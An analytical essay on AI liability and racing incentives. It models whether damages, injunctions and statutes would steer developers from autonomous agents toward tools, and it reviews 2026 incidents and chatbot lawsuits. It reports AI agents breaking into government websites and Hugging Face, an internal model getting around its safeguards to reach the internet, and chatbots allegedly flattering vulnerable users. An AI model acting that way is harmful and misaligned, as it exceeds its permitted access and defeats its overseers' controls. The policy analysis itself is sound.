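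In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting public health data broke into three Australian government websites and opened private files about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September through a public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same report found that the agent had broken no existing law and that OpenAI would probably face no penalty. The police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

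The next developer may be treated less leniently. Australia plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties, and its officials are considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive said he wanted OpenAI to provide $100m worth of computing power instead of suing it, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). That is less than a day's revenue at an annual run rate of $40bn.

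A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack in a California state court in September (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). As of mid-November 2026, neither incident appears to have led to an award, a settlement or a fine.

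A court order could cost OpenAI far more than damages would. If half of its $40bn in annual revenue came from agents and an order stopped it from selling them for a month, it would lose about $1.7bn in revenue, seventeen times what Hugging Face's chief executive asked for.

Liability bills have been small so far, partly because victims could show little harm. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach minor. Strict liability would have made a claim easier to win, but compensation would still have been limited to what the victims lost. Companies in Australia can also choose whether to disclose a break-in by their agents, so some victims may never learn that they have a claim.

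### The break-even calculation

If a company earns $60bn a year from agents, expected damages of $6bn a year would offset a tenth of that revenue. Sixty incidents a year like the one at Hugging Face would produce that total if damages were $100m for each.

But a company choosing between agents and tools compares profits, and it would earn something from the tools. Suppose they would bring in half as much as the agents, so that switching costs the company $30bn of revenue. The profit it loses depends on which costs would shrink along with its revenue:

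- If all its costs shrank in proportion, it would lose only its profit margin. Anthropic's operating margin was 8% in the second quarter of 2026, which gives a loss of $2.4bn a year.
- If only computing costs shrank, it would lose much more. Computing and infrastructure took up 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The company would lose the other 45%, or $13.5bn a year.
- If no costs shrank, it would lose the full $30bn.

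The last case is extreme but not absurd. Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for computing power even if it doesn't use it, and EconoTimes reports that about $70.7bn of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. The company could use some of that computing power for tools, but it would still need customers for them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend. A liability law will therefore be less able to steer a company toward tools if it is passed after the company has signed such contracts.

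Each of the table's last three columns shows what would cancel the agents' advantage without any other liability, if the tools do no harm. The $131.7bn in the final column is Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

| Costs that shrink with revenue | Profit lost per year | $100m incidents per year | Yearly chance of a $500bn catastrophe, if the company can pay in full | Yearly chance, if it can pay only $131.7bn |
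|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $2.4bn | 24 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Computing only | $13.5bn | 135 | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| None | $30bn | 300 | 6.0% | 22.8% |

Incidents like those of 2026 would have to become far more common or far more expensive to reach even the lowest threshold. Catastrophe risk could reach it more easily. But if the invented agent's 1% risk were spread evenly over ten years, it would add only about $0.5bn a year to the company's expected liability. A business as large as Anthropic's could absorb that, unless the risk grew with the number of agents it ran. The risk could plausibly grow this way, since a flaw in one model affects every copy.

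Anthropic could pay much more than most companies. According to Understanding AI, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash at the end of June, excluding banks. But Anthropic's $131.7bn is about 41% of the $320bn it took for the invented firm to prefer the tool, and Anthropic's suppliers also have claims on the money.

The result depends heavily on how good the tools are. If they brought in only $9bn, the company would give up $51bn of revenue, and the middle estimate would rise from $13.5bn to about $23bn a year. Profit margins also matter, because agents use more computing power and the company might therefore keep more of each dollar it earns from tools. If it kept 10% of $60bn from agents and 20% of $30bn from tools, it would earn $6bn either way, and any liability gap would make it switch.

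Customers might bear some of the cost. To cover $13.5bn of expected damages, the company would have to charge 22.5% more for its agents. If customers kept buying as much as before, it would have no reason to switch to tools. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, which suggests strong demand but doesn't show how they would react to higher prices. Anthropic warns investors that customers could move to cheaper or open-source models. Some of those models would come from developers with too little money for the same liability to deter them, so customers might leave Anthropic without giving up agents.

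Past payments can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because a few years without one reveal little about a small risk. Anthropic warns investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But the warning doesn't estimate how likely such an incident is, and companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

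Past payments also don't show what companies would owe under a stricter rule. Victims who have no case under current law could win compensation, but developers would also work harder to prevent accidents, so total payments could rise by less than the change in the law suggests, or even fall. The steering effect depends on the liability a company expects if it builds agents, including liability for harm it would avoid by building tools instead.

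### Agents inside the laboratory

The break-even calculation leaves out the agents that developers use themselves. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company doesn't define a contribution. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high figure because it sells the programming agent.

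A more useful measure is what Anthropic could charge for the same work. In April 2026, its own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, was worth more than it spent on staff, excluding pay in shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September. If they cost an average of $400,000 each a year, an invented figure, internal use worth as much as the payroll would come to about $2.1bn a year. Adding that would nearly double the lowest estimate in the table.

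List prices may understate the benefit, especially if faster research lets a company release a better model before its rivals. Anthropic told investors that using each version of Claude to help build the next speeds up its progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this to be Anthropic's core business plan and reads the filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

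A law that covered only the products a company sells would not reduce this benefit, because the company could sell tools to the public and keep its most capable agents for its own researchers. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while working for a customer. Aguirre's rule would cover such agents because it makes developers liable for building and running a dangerous system, even one they never sell.

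## Races in which the first firm expects to take most of the market

Being first with a working agent may be worth more than the profit on the agent itself, because the first firm might go on to take most of the market. If W is the value of winning the market and g is how much building the agent raises the firm's chance of winning it, the firm builds the agent if

P(A) − P(T) + g·W > L(A) − L(T).

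Under full liability, the hypothetical firm nets $4bn from the agent and $5.8bn from the tool. It switches back to the agent if g·W, the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the prize, exceeds the $1.8bn difference. If the agent raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, any prize above $18bn is enough.

Aguirre thinks AI companies are racing for a significant fraction of the world's $100tn of annual output. A prize of 1% of one year's output would be $1tn. With 10 percentage points at stake, the liability gap would have to exceed $104bn to stop the hypothetical firm, so the agent's chance of a $500bn catastrophe would have to be above 20%.

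Suppose two identical firms compete for a $40bn prize. Each is fully liable for its own product, and a firm with an agent has a 60% chance of beating a firm with a tool. The table shows one firm's expected net gain, including the prize, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival builds a tool | Rival builds an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm builds a tool | 25.8 | 21.8 |
| Firm builds an agent | 28.0 | 24.0 |

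Each firm gains $2.2bn by building an agent instead of a tool, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build agents, and each ends up $1.8bn worse off than if both had built tools. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The liability gap would have to rise from $5.8bn to more than $8bn to make tools the better choice for each firm.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

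If the AI works, the winning team gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than losing, so it gains s·e·ε/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(e·n). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

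When µ and the enmity e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity makes two teams completely safe and lowers the chance of disaster with five teams to 60%.

The race is more dangerous when every team can see the others' skill. The most skilled team then always wins, but the size of its lead limits how safe it can be without losing. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Laws that make developers publish what their models can do might therefore intensify a close race, even if they help victims in court.

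### Adding liability to the race

The model has no liability in it. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it assumes that a disaster affects all the firms equally. Suppose instead that the winner also has to pay damages after a disaster, and let d be those damages as a fraction of the prize. With e = 1 and no information, the same balancing gives

s = µ/n + d/(1 + d).

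With two teams and µ = 1, damages worth half the prize would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 17%. With five teams, they would cut it from 80% to 47%. But d includes only what the winner can pay. If the prize is $1tn and the winner has $50bn when disaster strikes, the chance of disaster with two teams falls only to 45%.

A firm that has already taken most of the market could pay more in damages, but it may then see them as an affordable cost of winning. It may also expect to escape the law altogether, for instance because the government has come to depend on its systems.

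A firm that is losing may care even less about liability. If it has $5bn left and expects to go bankrupt unless it wins, a court can take only money that it would have lost anyway. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to develop less safely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of a similar game. In each round, a company takes either a safe step or an unsafe one, which carries it 50% further but adds to its risk of a setback. The leader at the end wins the prize, and only the leader can suffer the setback, which wipes out everything it has earned. A company that takes unsafe steps and still loses faces no penalty for them, much like the firm that expects to go bankrupt. People playing a game have less at stake than executives do, so the experiment supports the idea but doesn't show how strong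 the effect would be in a real company.

Harm to the companies themselves may not restrain them either. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who could release AGI. A catastrophe hurts the one that waits as much as the one that goes first, so its size doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Elon Musk seems to have reasoned similarly. Friedman quotes him saying that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Tan's result assumes that waiting does nothing to reduce the risk, which is plausible for a firm with an equally reckless rival close behind it but much less so for one with a clear lead.

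Liability changes the comparison because only the leader pays. Tan finds that liability prevents premature release if it equals the combined harm to both players, which would be $500bn for the hypothetical agent. He wants the leader to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it for releasing an AI without independent safety certification, even if no harm follows. But in his formula, the leader pays only if the AI turns out to be misaligned. If the firm forfeited the deposit whether or not the AI was misaligned, $5bn would be enough in his model, and a firm with $50bn could put that up.

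Tan concedes that a leader might still rationally give up its collateral if losing the race would mean losing everything. He therefore also suggests making the winner share the prize. If the winner of the $40bn prize had to give 30% of it to the loser, winning would be worth only $16bn more than losing. The 10 percentage points that building an agent adds to a firm's chance of winning would then be worth $1.6bn, less than the $1.8bn the firm gives up to get them, so both firms would build tools. With a $1tn prize, the winner would have to give up about 49%, which would also remove much of the incentive to compete by making better products.

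### Rules that bind every competitor

If a legislature raised the liability gap to $9bn for both firms in the table, both would build tools, and each would still have an even chance of winning. If it raised the gap for only one firm, that firm would still switch to tools, but its rival would go on building agents. The chance of winning for the firm that switched would drop to 40%, which would cost it $4bn on average.

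*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this difference matters to the public. The model has three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they spend half of it and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit, set to maximise the labs' joint value, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one lab kept to the limit, its rivals would slow down a little and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%, so the public would get 27% of the benefit.

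The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan tuned the model so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The results illustrate how a race might work and don't predict the actual risk. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common limit reduces it to about 4%.

A shared liability rule is weaker than a shared limit, because each lab can still choose its own speed. Gan doesn't model liability, but one intermediate case comes close, in which the labs still compete for the prize while each counts all the danger its research creates for the others. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, or from 25% to about 8%. Liability might therefore achieve more than half of what a shared limit would, if the labs could pay. It might achieve more if they also had to pay for harm to the public, which the labs in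 the model ignore.

### Foreign and open-weight rivals

American law does not bind every competitor. American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the argument to tort law, saying that "every month matters" in AI development and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by far more than a month.

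In Gan's model, a month's lead raises the chance of winning for one of three equal labs by about 1.7 percentage points, and a six-month lead raises it by about 11. A month's lead is therefore worth about $0.7bn if the prize is $40bn, and about $17bn if it is $1tn. These figures are only illustrative, because Gan chose how much a lead matters in the model to fit an assumed pace of research. A ruling that delayed every American lab equally would leave their chances against one another unchanged, and they would lose ground only to foreign labs.

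A legislature can reduce that disadvantage by attaching liability to sales in its own market. If everyone who sells an agent to American customers owes the same damages, a Chinese developer has no legal advantage in the American market, and an American developer can't avoid the liability by moving its laboratory abroad while keeping its American customers. Courts might struggle to collect from a foreign company with few American assets, but the law could require collateral before the company sells anything, as Tan suggests for AGI.

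Graded liability wouldn't help against an agent that attacks American computers from abroad. Nor would it do much about open-weight models that people download and run themselves, since there may be no seller to sue. And damages don't deter a foreign government that wants AGI for military reasons.

These gaps weaken the rule, but it still has some use. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint still lowers the risk, and its rivals slow down somewhat if the cut is large. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. If so, part of the foreign threat that American companies cite is a response to their own speed. But Gan finds that a small cut by one lab may have no effect on its rivals, so we can't count on China to match a modest American slowdown.

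### How long a lead lasts

The value of winning a race depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose the winner earns an extra $20bn a year until its rivals catch up. If they catch up in six months, winning is worth $10bn, and raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth $1bn. That is too little to make the hypothetical firm switch back to the agent, which would require a lead of about 11 months.

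Commercial leads in AI have not been secure so far. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and dominated the early chatbot market, but by August 2026 Anthropic reportedly had a higher revenue run rate. Anthropic could lose its lead too, because customers can switch again.

Anthropic's rise also shows how much a company can gain in a year by getting ahead. Anthropic was worth about $1.5tn when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Its investors may expect a lasting lead, or they may expect several AI companies to prosper. In the second case, much of that value doesn't depend on coming first, and a company could earn some of it by selling tools.

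Fast imitation should make racing less attractive. Gan finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by their common limit. Open-weight rivals make liability harder to enforce, but they may also shrink the reward for winning, which weakens liability's effect. Automated research could make racing more attractive, because a lead of a few months could grow if each model helps to build the next, as Anthropic says Claude does. Managers who expect a permanent lead will race for one even if they turn out to be wrong.

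### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers slowed down several times in 2026, although no law required them to. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on models meant for release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models. The company said this came at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

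Anthropic went further on 30 November, because no incident had forced it to act. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones, which limits how quickly the company can use a lead to gain a larger one.

In Gan's model, a six-week delay would lower the chance of winning for one of three equal labs by about 2.3 percentage points, a loss worth $23bn if the prize is $1tn. A company that accepts such a delay presumably doesn't believe a few weeks will decide the race. Anthropic's investors also seemed calm. Its shares rose 16% that day, though UA.News notes that a broker had just recommended them and that they had joined a major share index. The delay may also set Anthropic back less than six weeks, because it continued its smaller research projects.

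These pauses are good evidence that a company can hold back for weeks on its own, but weak evidence that it would give up agents. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), but it still plans to train the next model. In Shavell's terms, it took more care and briefly reduced its activity. The companies also still faced liability under ordinary tort law, and OpenAI was already being sued over the attack on Hugging Face.

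For anything longer, they want rules that bind their rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only a law can ensure everyone complies. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. In an open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies describe intense pressure on each company "not to unilaterally slow". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

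The companies also have selfish reasons to want such rules. A limit that preserves everyone's rank suits whoever is ahead, and critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation that would protect it from competitors. Slower development would also save the labs money, as the journalist Reed Albergotti points out. But the labs can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because that could count as collusion. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no limit on speed.

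Amodei would prefer a law that bars companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm. But his proposals, as UA.News describes them, rely on limits and inspections to slow the race and would not raise the damages for building agents.

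## The delay between harm, judgment and precedent

Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks. The lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, took more than a year to settle and never produced a verdict. Companies that measure their lead over competitors in weeks may give little weight to damages they might owe years later, under a rule that courts have yet to work out.

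Three delays separate a firm's decision from its consequences, and each weakens a different incentive:

- Between release and harm, the firm collects profits while the damage is still in the future. This weakens its incentive to choose a safe design at the start.
- Between harm and payment, the firm keeps money that it owes to victims and can invest it. This shrinks the damages as the firm counts them.
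- Between the first cases and a settled rule, the firm can't tell whether it will owe more for an agent than for a tool. This weakens its incentive to choose the tool in particular.

### What late payment does to the firm's choice

A firm that can earn 15% a year on its money needs to set aside about $0.50 today to pay $1 in five years. Suppose the invented firm can pay any judgment in full, but does so five years after the harm. The present value of its expected liability for the agent falls from $6bn to about $3bn, so it builds the agent. The table shows how the result changes with the delay, the interest that courts add to damages and the firm's discount rate. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and both products are under strict liability.

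| When the firm pays | Agent nets | Tool nets | Firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4.0 | 5.8 | Tool |
| After 2 years | 5.5 | 5.8 | Tool |
| After 5 years | 7.0 | 5.9 | Agent |
| After 5 years, with 10% simple interest from the date of harm | 5.5 | 5.9 | Tool |
| After 5 years, with 10% interest for the last year only | 6.7 | 5.9 | Agent |
| After 5 years, if the firm discounts at 5% instead of 15% | 5.3 | 5.8 | Tool |

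At 15%, the firm switches to the agent once the delay exceeds about two years and eight months.

Interest can undo the effect of late payment, depending on when it starts. California charges 10% a year on most unpaid judgments. In injury cases, that interest generally starts at the judgment, or at an earlier settlement offer if the defendant refused it and the plaintiff then won more than the offer. A developer that fights for four years, loses, and pays a year later may owe interest only for that last year. A legislature could fix this by starting interest at the injury, but that would make no difference for a catastrophe whose damages already exceed what the firm owns.

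Accounting rules bring some of the cost forward. American companies must record a loss as soon as they consider it probable and can estimate it, even if they will pay much later. Recording the loss lowers reported profit immediately, which matters to a chief executive whose bonus depends on profit. But the company keeps the cash until it pays, and it can't record a loss for a catastrophe that has only a 1% chance of happening.

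Investors can react faster than accountants, since shares may fall on the day the harm becomes public. That solves the problem of managers who expect to leave before the judgment, but the fall may be smaller than the judgment itself. If investors also discount at 15%, a $500bn judgment due in five years should reduce the company's value today by only about $250bn. They may well use a lower rate, because 15% is a return people expect from a risky venture, and a likely court judgment is more like a debt. At a discount rate below about 7.7%, the invented firm would build the tool despite a five-year wait.

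The wait between release and harm is harder to offset, because nobody charges interest on a debt that doesn't exist yet. If the harm came three years after the profits, discounting at 15% would reduce the liability gap from $5.8bn to $3.8bn, just enough to make the firm choose the agent. Some discounting is reasonable for the public too, but governments typically use rates of a few percent. For AI this wait may be short. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, in May 2024, and Adam Raine died eleven months later.

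### The chatbot cases

By November 2026, no court had awarded damages for that year's agent incidents, so the best evidence on timing comes from lawsuits over chatbots. Character.AI makes an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI ten months later. The table lists these two cases and related suits alongside some of the systems that AI companies released in the meantime.

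| Date | In court | New systems |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | |
| May 2025 | A judge lets Garcia's main claims go ahead | OpenAI's programming agent Codex; Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue | GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | |
| January 2026 | Garcia settles; a court hears a request to coordinate the OpenAI cases | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
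| September 2026 | Thirty more suits, over a school shooting in Canada | GPT-6 Astra |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT |
| December 2026 | 33 coordinated suits are pending in San Francisco | |

Garcia's case produced one important ruling on 21 May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss Garcia's tort claims on free-speech grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). That decision took seven months and only allowed the case to continue. Character.AI asked for permission to appeal immediately, with support from the free-speech group FIRE. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal at that stage. FIRE warned that without permission, higher courts might not review the ruling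 for years, if ever.

The OpenAI cases have multiplied faster than courts have resolved them. OpenAI blames Adam Raine's death on his "misuse" of ChatGPT and points out that its terms of service forbid asking for advice about suicide, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. A court would have to decide what caused the death as well as whether the design was defective. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) dates the request to bring the Raine case and similar ones before one judge to November 2025. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases, and the question of whether ChatGPT is legally a product was still open, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

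Coordination should save time because one judge can answer shared questions once, but the state governments have filed separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, expect nine state courts to consider many of the same claims in parallel, which could produce conflicting answers. They also note that the eight newest suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making false statements about safety. If the states won on that charge, developers would have reason to advertise more carefully, but the rulings would do little to settle who is liable when an agent does damage. Iowa's suit is the exception because it includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

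Companies changed their products before courts reached judgments. Character.AI banned users under 18 from open-ended chat. This was a change in activity as well as care, since the company gave up a whole group of customers for its main service. After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors, though Thubron reports that it loosened its restrictions on mental health topics a month later. Publicity and pressure from politicians probably contributed alongside the lawsuits, but the response still came within months, which weakens the argument that slow courts leave companies free to ignore liability.

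### Settling without a precedent

On 7 January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case. The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and no appeal court decided whether its output is protected speech. Other plaintiffs can still cite Judge Conway's ruling, but a federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

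The court filings didn't disclose the terms either, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Other developers know that Character.AI and Google chose to settle, but not for how much, so they can't use the settlement to estimate their own liability.

A company that expects many similar claims has good reason to settle those that could set a costly precedent. Suppose it faces 100 claims, and taking one to trial carries a 50% chance of an appeal ruling that adds $5m to the cost of each. Avoiding that trial is worth $250m to the company, far more than one family could expect to win. The company can settle that case generously and go to trial where the facts favour it. Precedents may then come disproportionately from cases that developers expected to win.

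The families' settlement came less than two years after Sewell's death, well within the range of delays at which the invented firm would still choose the tool. But settling early doesn't restore the full incentive. If a company expects to lose a $10m judgment in three years, the present value of that loss is about $6.6m at a 15% discount rate. Apart from legal costs, bad publicity and the wish to avoid a precedent, the company has no reason to offer more than that, and a family that needs money soon may accept less.

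Companies find it harder to avoid precedent by settling as more plaintiffs sue, because they have to reach agreement with all of them. State attorneys general may also care more than a bereaved family about winning a public ruling, but they settle too, as they did with Meta in August 2026 over similar claims about children and social media.

Until courts settle the rule, a developer has to guess it. Suppose the invented firm thinks courts are equally likely to apply strict liability or negligence to AI. It then counts only half of the $5.8bn gap and builds the agent, even if it would pay any judgment immediately. It would prefer the tool only if it put the chance of strict liability above 69%. The firm can't assume it will avoid strict liability for harm that occurs before the ruling, because courts normally apply a new judge-made rule to the case before them and to other cases about earlier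 harm. But by the time the rule is clear, the firm will already have done the research and hired the staff to build agents.

### From one model to the next

Even a verdict in the San Francisco cases might soon become outdated. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, says the coordinated claims concern the design and deployment of GPT-4o. That model was over two and a half years old by December 2026. If a jury found that it flattered vulnerable users into dependence, OpenAI could argue in the next case that its newer models behave differently. The finding would be even less relevant to a case about an agent that breaks into a website, where the victim has never spoken to the system.

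In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) replies that the basic elements of negligence are stable. Plaintiffs everywhere have to prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage, and a company can plan with these in mind before a court has ruled on its particular product. He thinks strict liability is even more predictable, because a firm doesn't need to know which precautions a court would demand.

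Weil's point about strict liability is persuasive as long as the firm knows that strict liability applies. His point about negligence is less useful for steering firms toward tools because, like Shavell, he expects courts to leave a company's choice of system out of the standard of care. The general standard may therefore carry over from GPT-4o to its successors without covering the choice between an agent and a tool.

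The history of cars supports both sides. Until 1916, an American driver hurt by a defective car could usually claim only from the dealer. New York's highest court then held in *MacPherson v. Buick* that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a driver whose wooden wheel had collapsed. The principle still applied after cars stopped using wooden wheels, and other states gradually adopted it. But half a century later, courts still disagreed about whether carmakers had to design cars that protect people in a crash. One federal appeals court ruled in 1966 that they didn't, and another in 1968 that they did.

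Judges kept revising the standard for defective designs. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, strict liability applied to design defects for several decades, until the 1998 edition of the Restatement replaced it with today's test, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Carmakers had a reason to inspect their wheels from 1916, but learned only much later whether they could owe damages for choosing a dangerous design, the kind of decision graded liability is meant to influence.

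### Ways to shorten the wait

A statute that set the standard in advance would address the third delay most directly. The invented firm could learn that agents carry strict liability before it chose one, instead of waiting for an appeal court to decide. Judges would still have to interpret terms such as "autonomy", so some uncertainty would remain. The legislature would also be choosing a rule before it had seen much harm. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, objects that strict liability for AI presumes courts can foresee all its consequences. A legislature that acted early would know even less than a court. A statute alone also wouldn't solve the problem of late payment. A firm that expected to pay after five years would still build the agent unless the law added interest from the date of harm.

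Presumptions can shorten individual cases by sparing victims from having to prove what is hardest to prove. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the conduct was wrongful by human standards, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the tort depended on a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI system had the one a court would infer from similar conduct by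 a person, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

Ramakrishnan proposes a more modest change within negligence. When a model's behavior closely resembles a crime, or the model plainly performs less safely than people are entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still side with the developer, so this change would probably do more to speed up settlements than to establish the legal rule.

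Both proposals would burden agents more than most tools, because a system that only answers questions has fewer ways to commit fraud or break into a computer. If a presumption cut the wait for payment from five years to two and a half, the hypothetical firm would narrowly prefer the tool.

Injunctions avoid the discounting problem because the firm loses sales immediately, whereas it might expect to pay damages five years after any harm. Suppose the invented agent's $10bn of profit arrives evenly over five years. An order that stopped sales for seven months would cost the firm about $1.2bn, enough to make the tool the better choice if the firm were certain of the order in advance. If it saw only a 25% chance of an order, the order would have to last more than two years to have the same effect.

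Courts can grant a preliminary injunction within weeks, while the case is still pending. But in American federal courts the plaintiff must normally show that irreparable harm is likely, and a 1% chance of catastrophe doesn't meet that test. Judges might therefore act only after a smaller accident, unless a legislature gave them the broader power that Aguirre wants. Judges would also be reluctant to shut down a system if thousands of businesses depended on it and experts disagreed about its risks.

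Some injunctions would narrow the liability gap. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Such an order would reduce a chatbot's revenue without affecting office agents.

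Money is also an obstacle for private plaintiffs. Courts often require whoever asks for a preliminary injunction to put up security to cover the defendant's lost sales if the order turns out to be a mistake. Few families could cover even a day of lost revenue at OpenAI. State governments are often exempt, so an attorney general is better placed than a victim to ask a court to halt an agent.

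## Defences for risks that could not have been known

A victim who can afford to sue and is able to wait may still lose, because in most of Europe a developer can escape strict liability for a defective product by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

If the invented firm could pay any judgment in full, it would net $4bn from the agent under strict liability and $5.8bn from the tool. A 36% chance that a court would excuse the catastrophe would cut the firm's expected damages by $1.8bn and make the two products equally profitable. If the chance were any higher, the firm would build the agent.

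### Three excuses

The developer of the agent that allegedly broke into a gym's booking software could offer three different excuses:

- Development risk: nobody could have discovered that the agent would do this.
- State of the art: people knew that it might, but nobody knew how to build a safer agent that could still do the job.
- Custom: other developers were releasing agents with the same safeguards.

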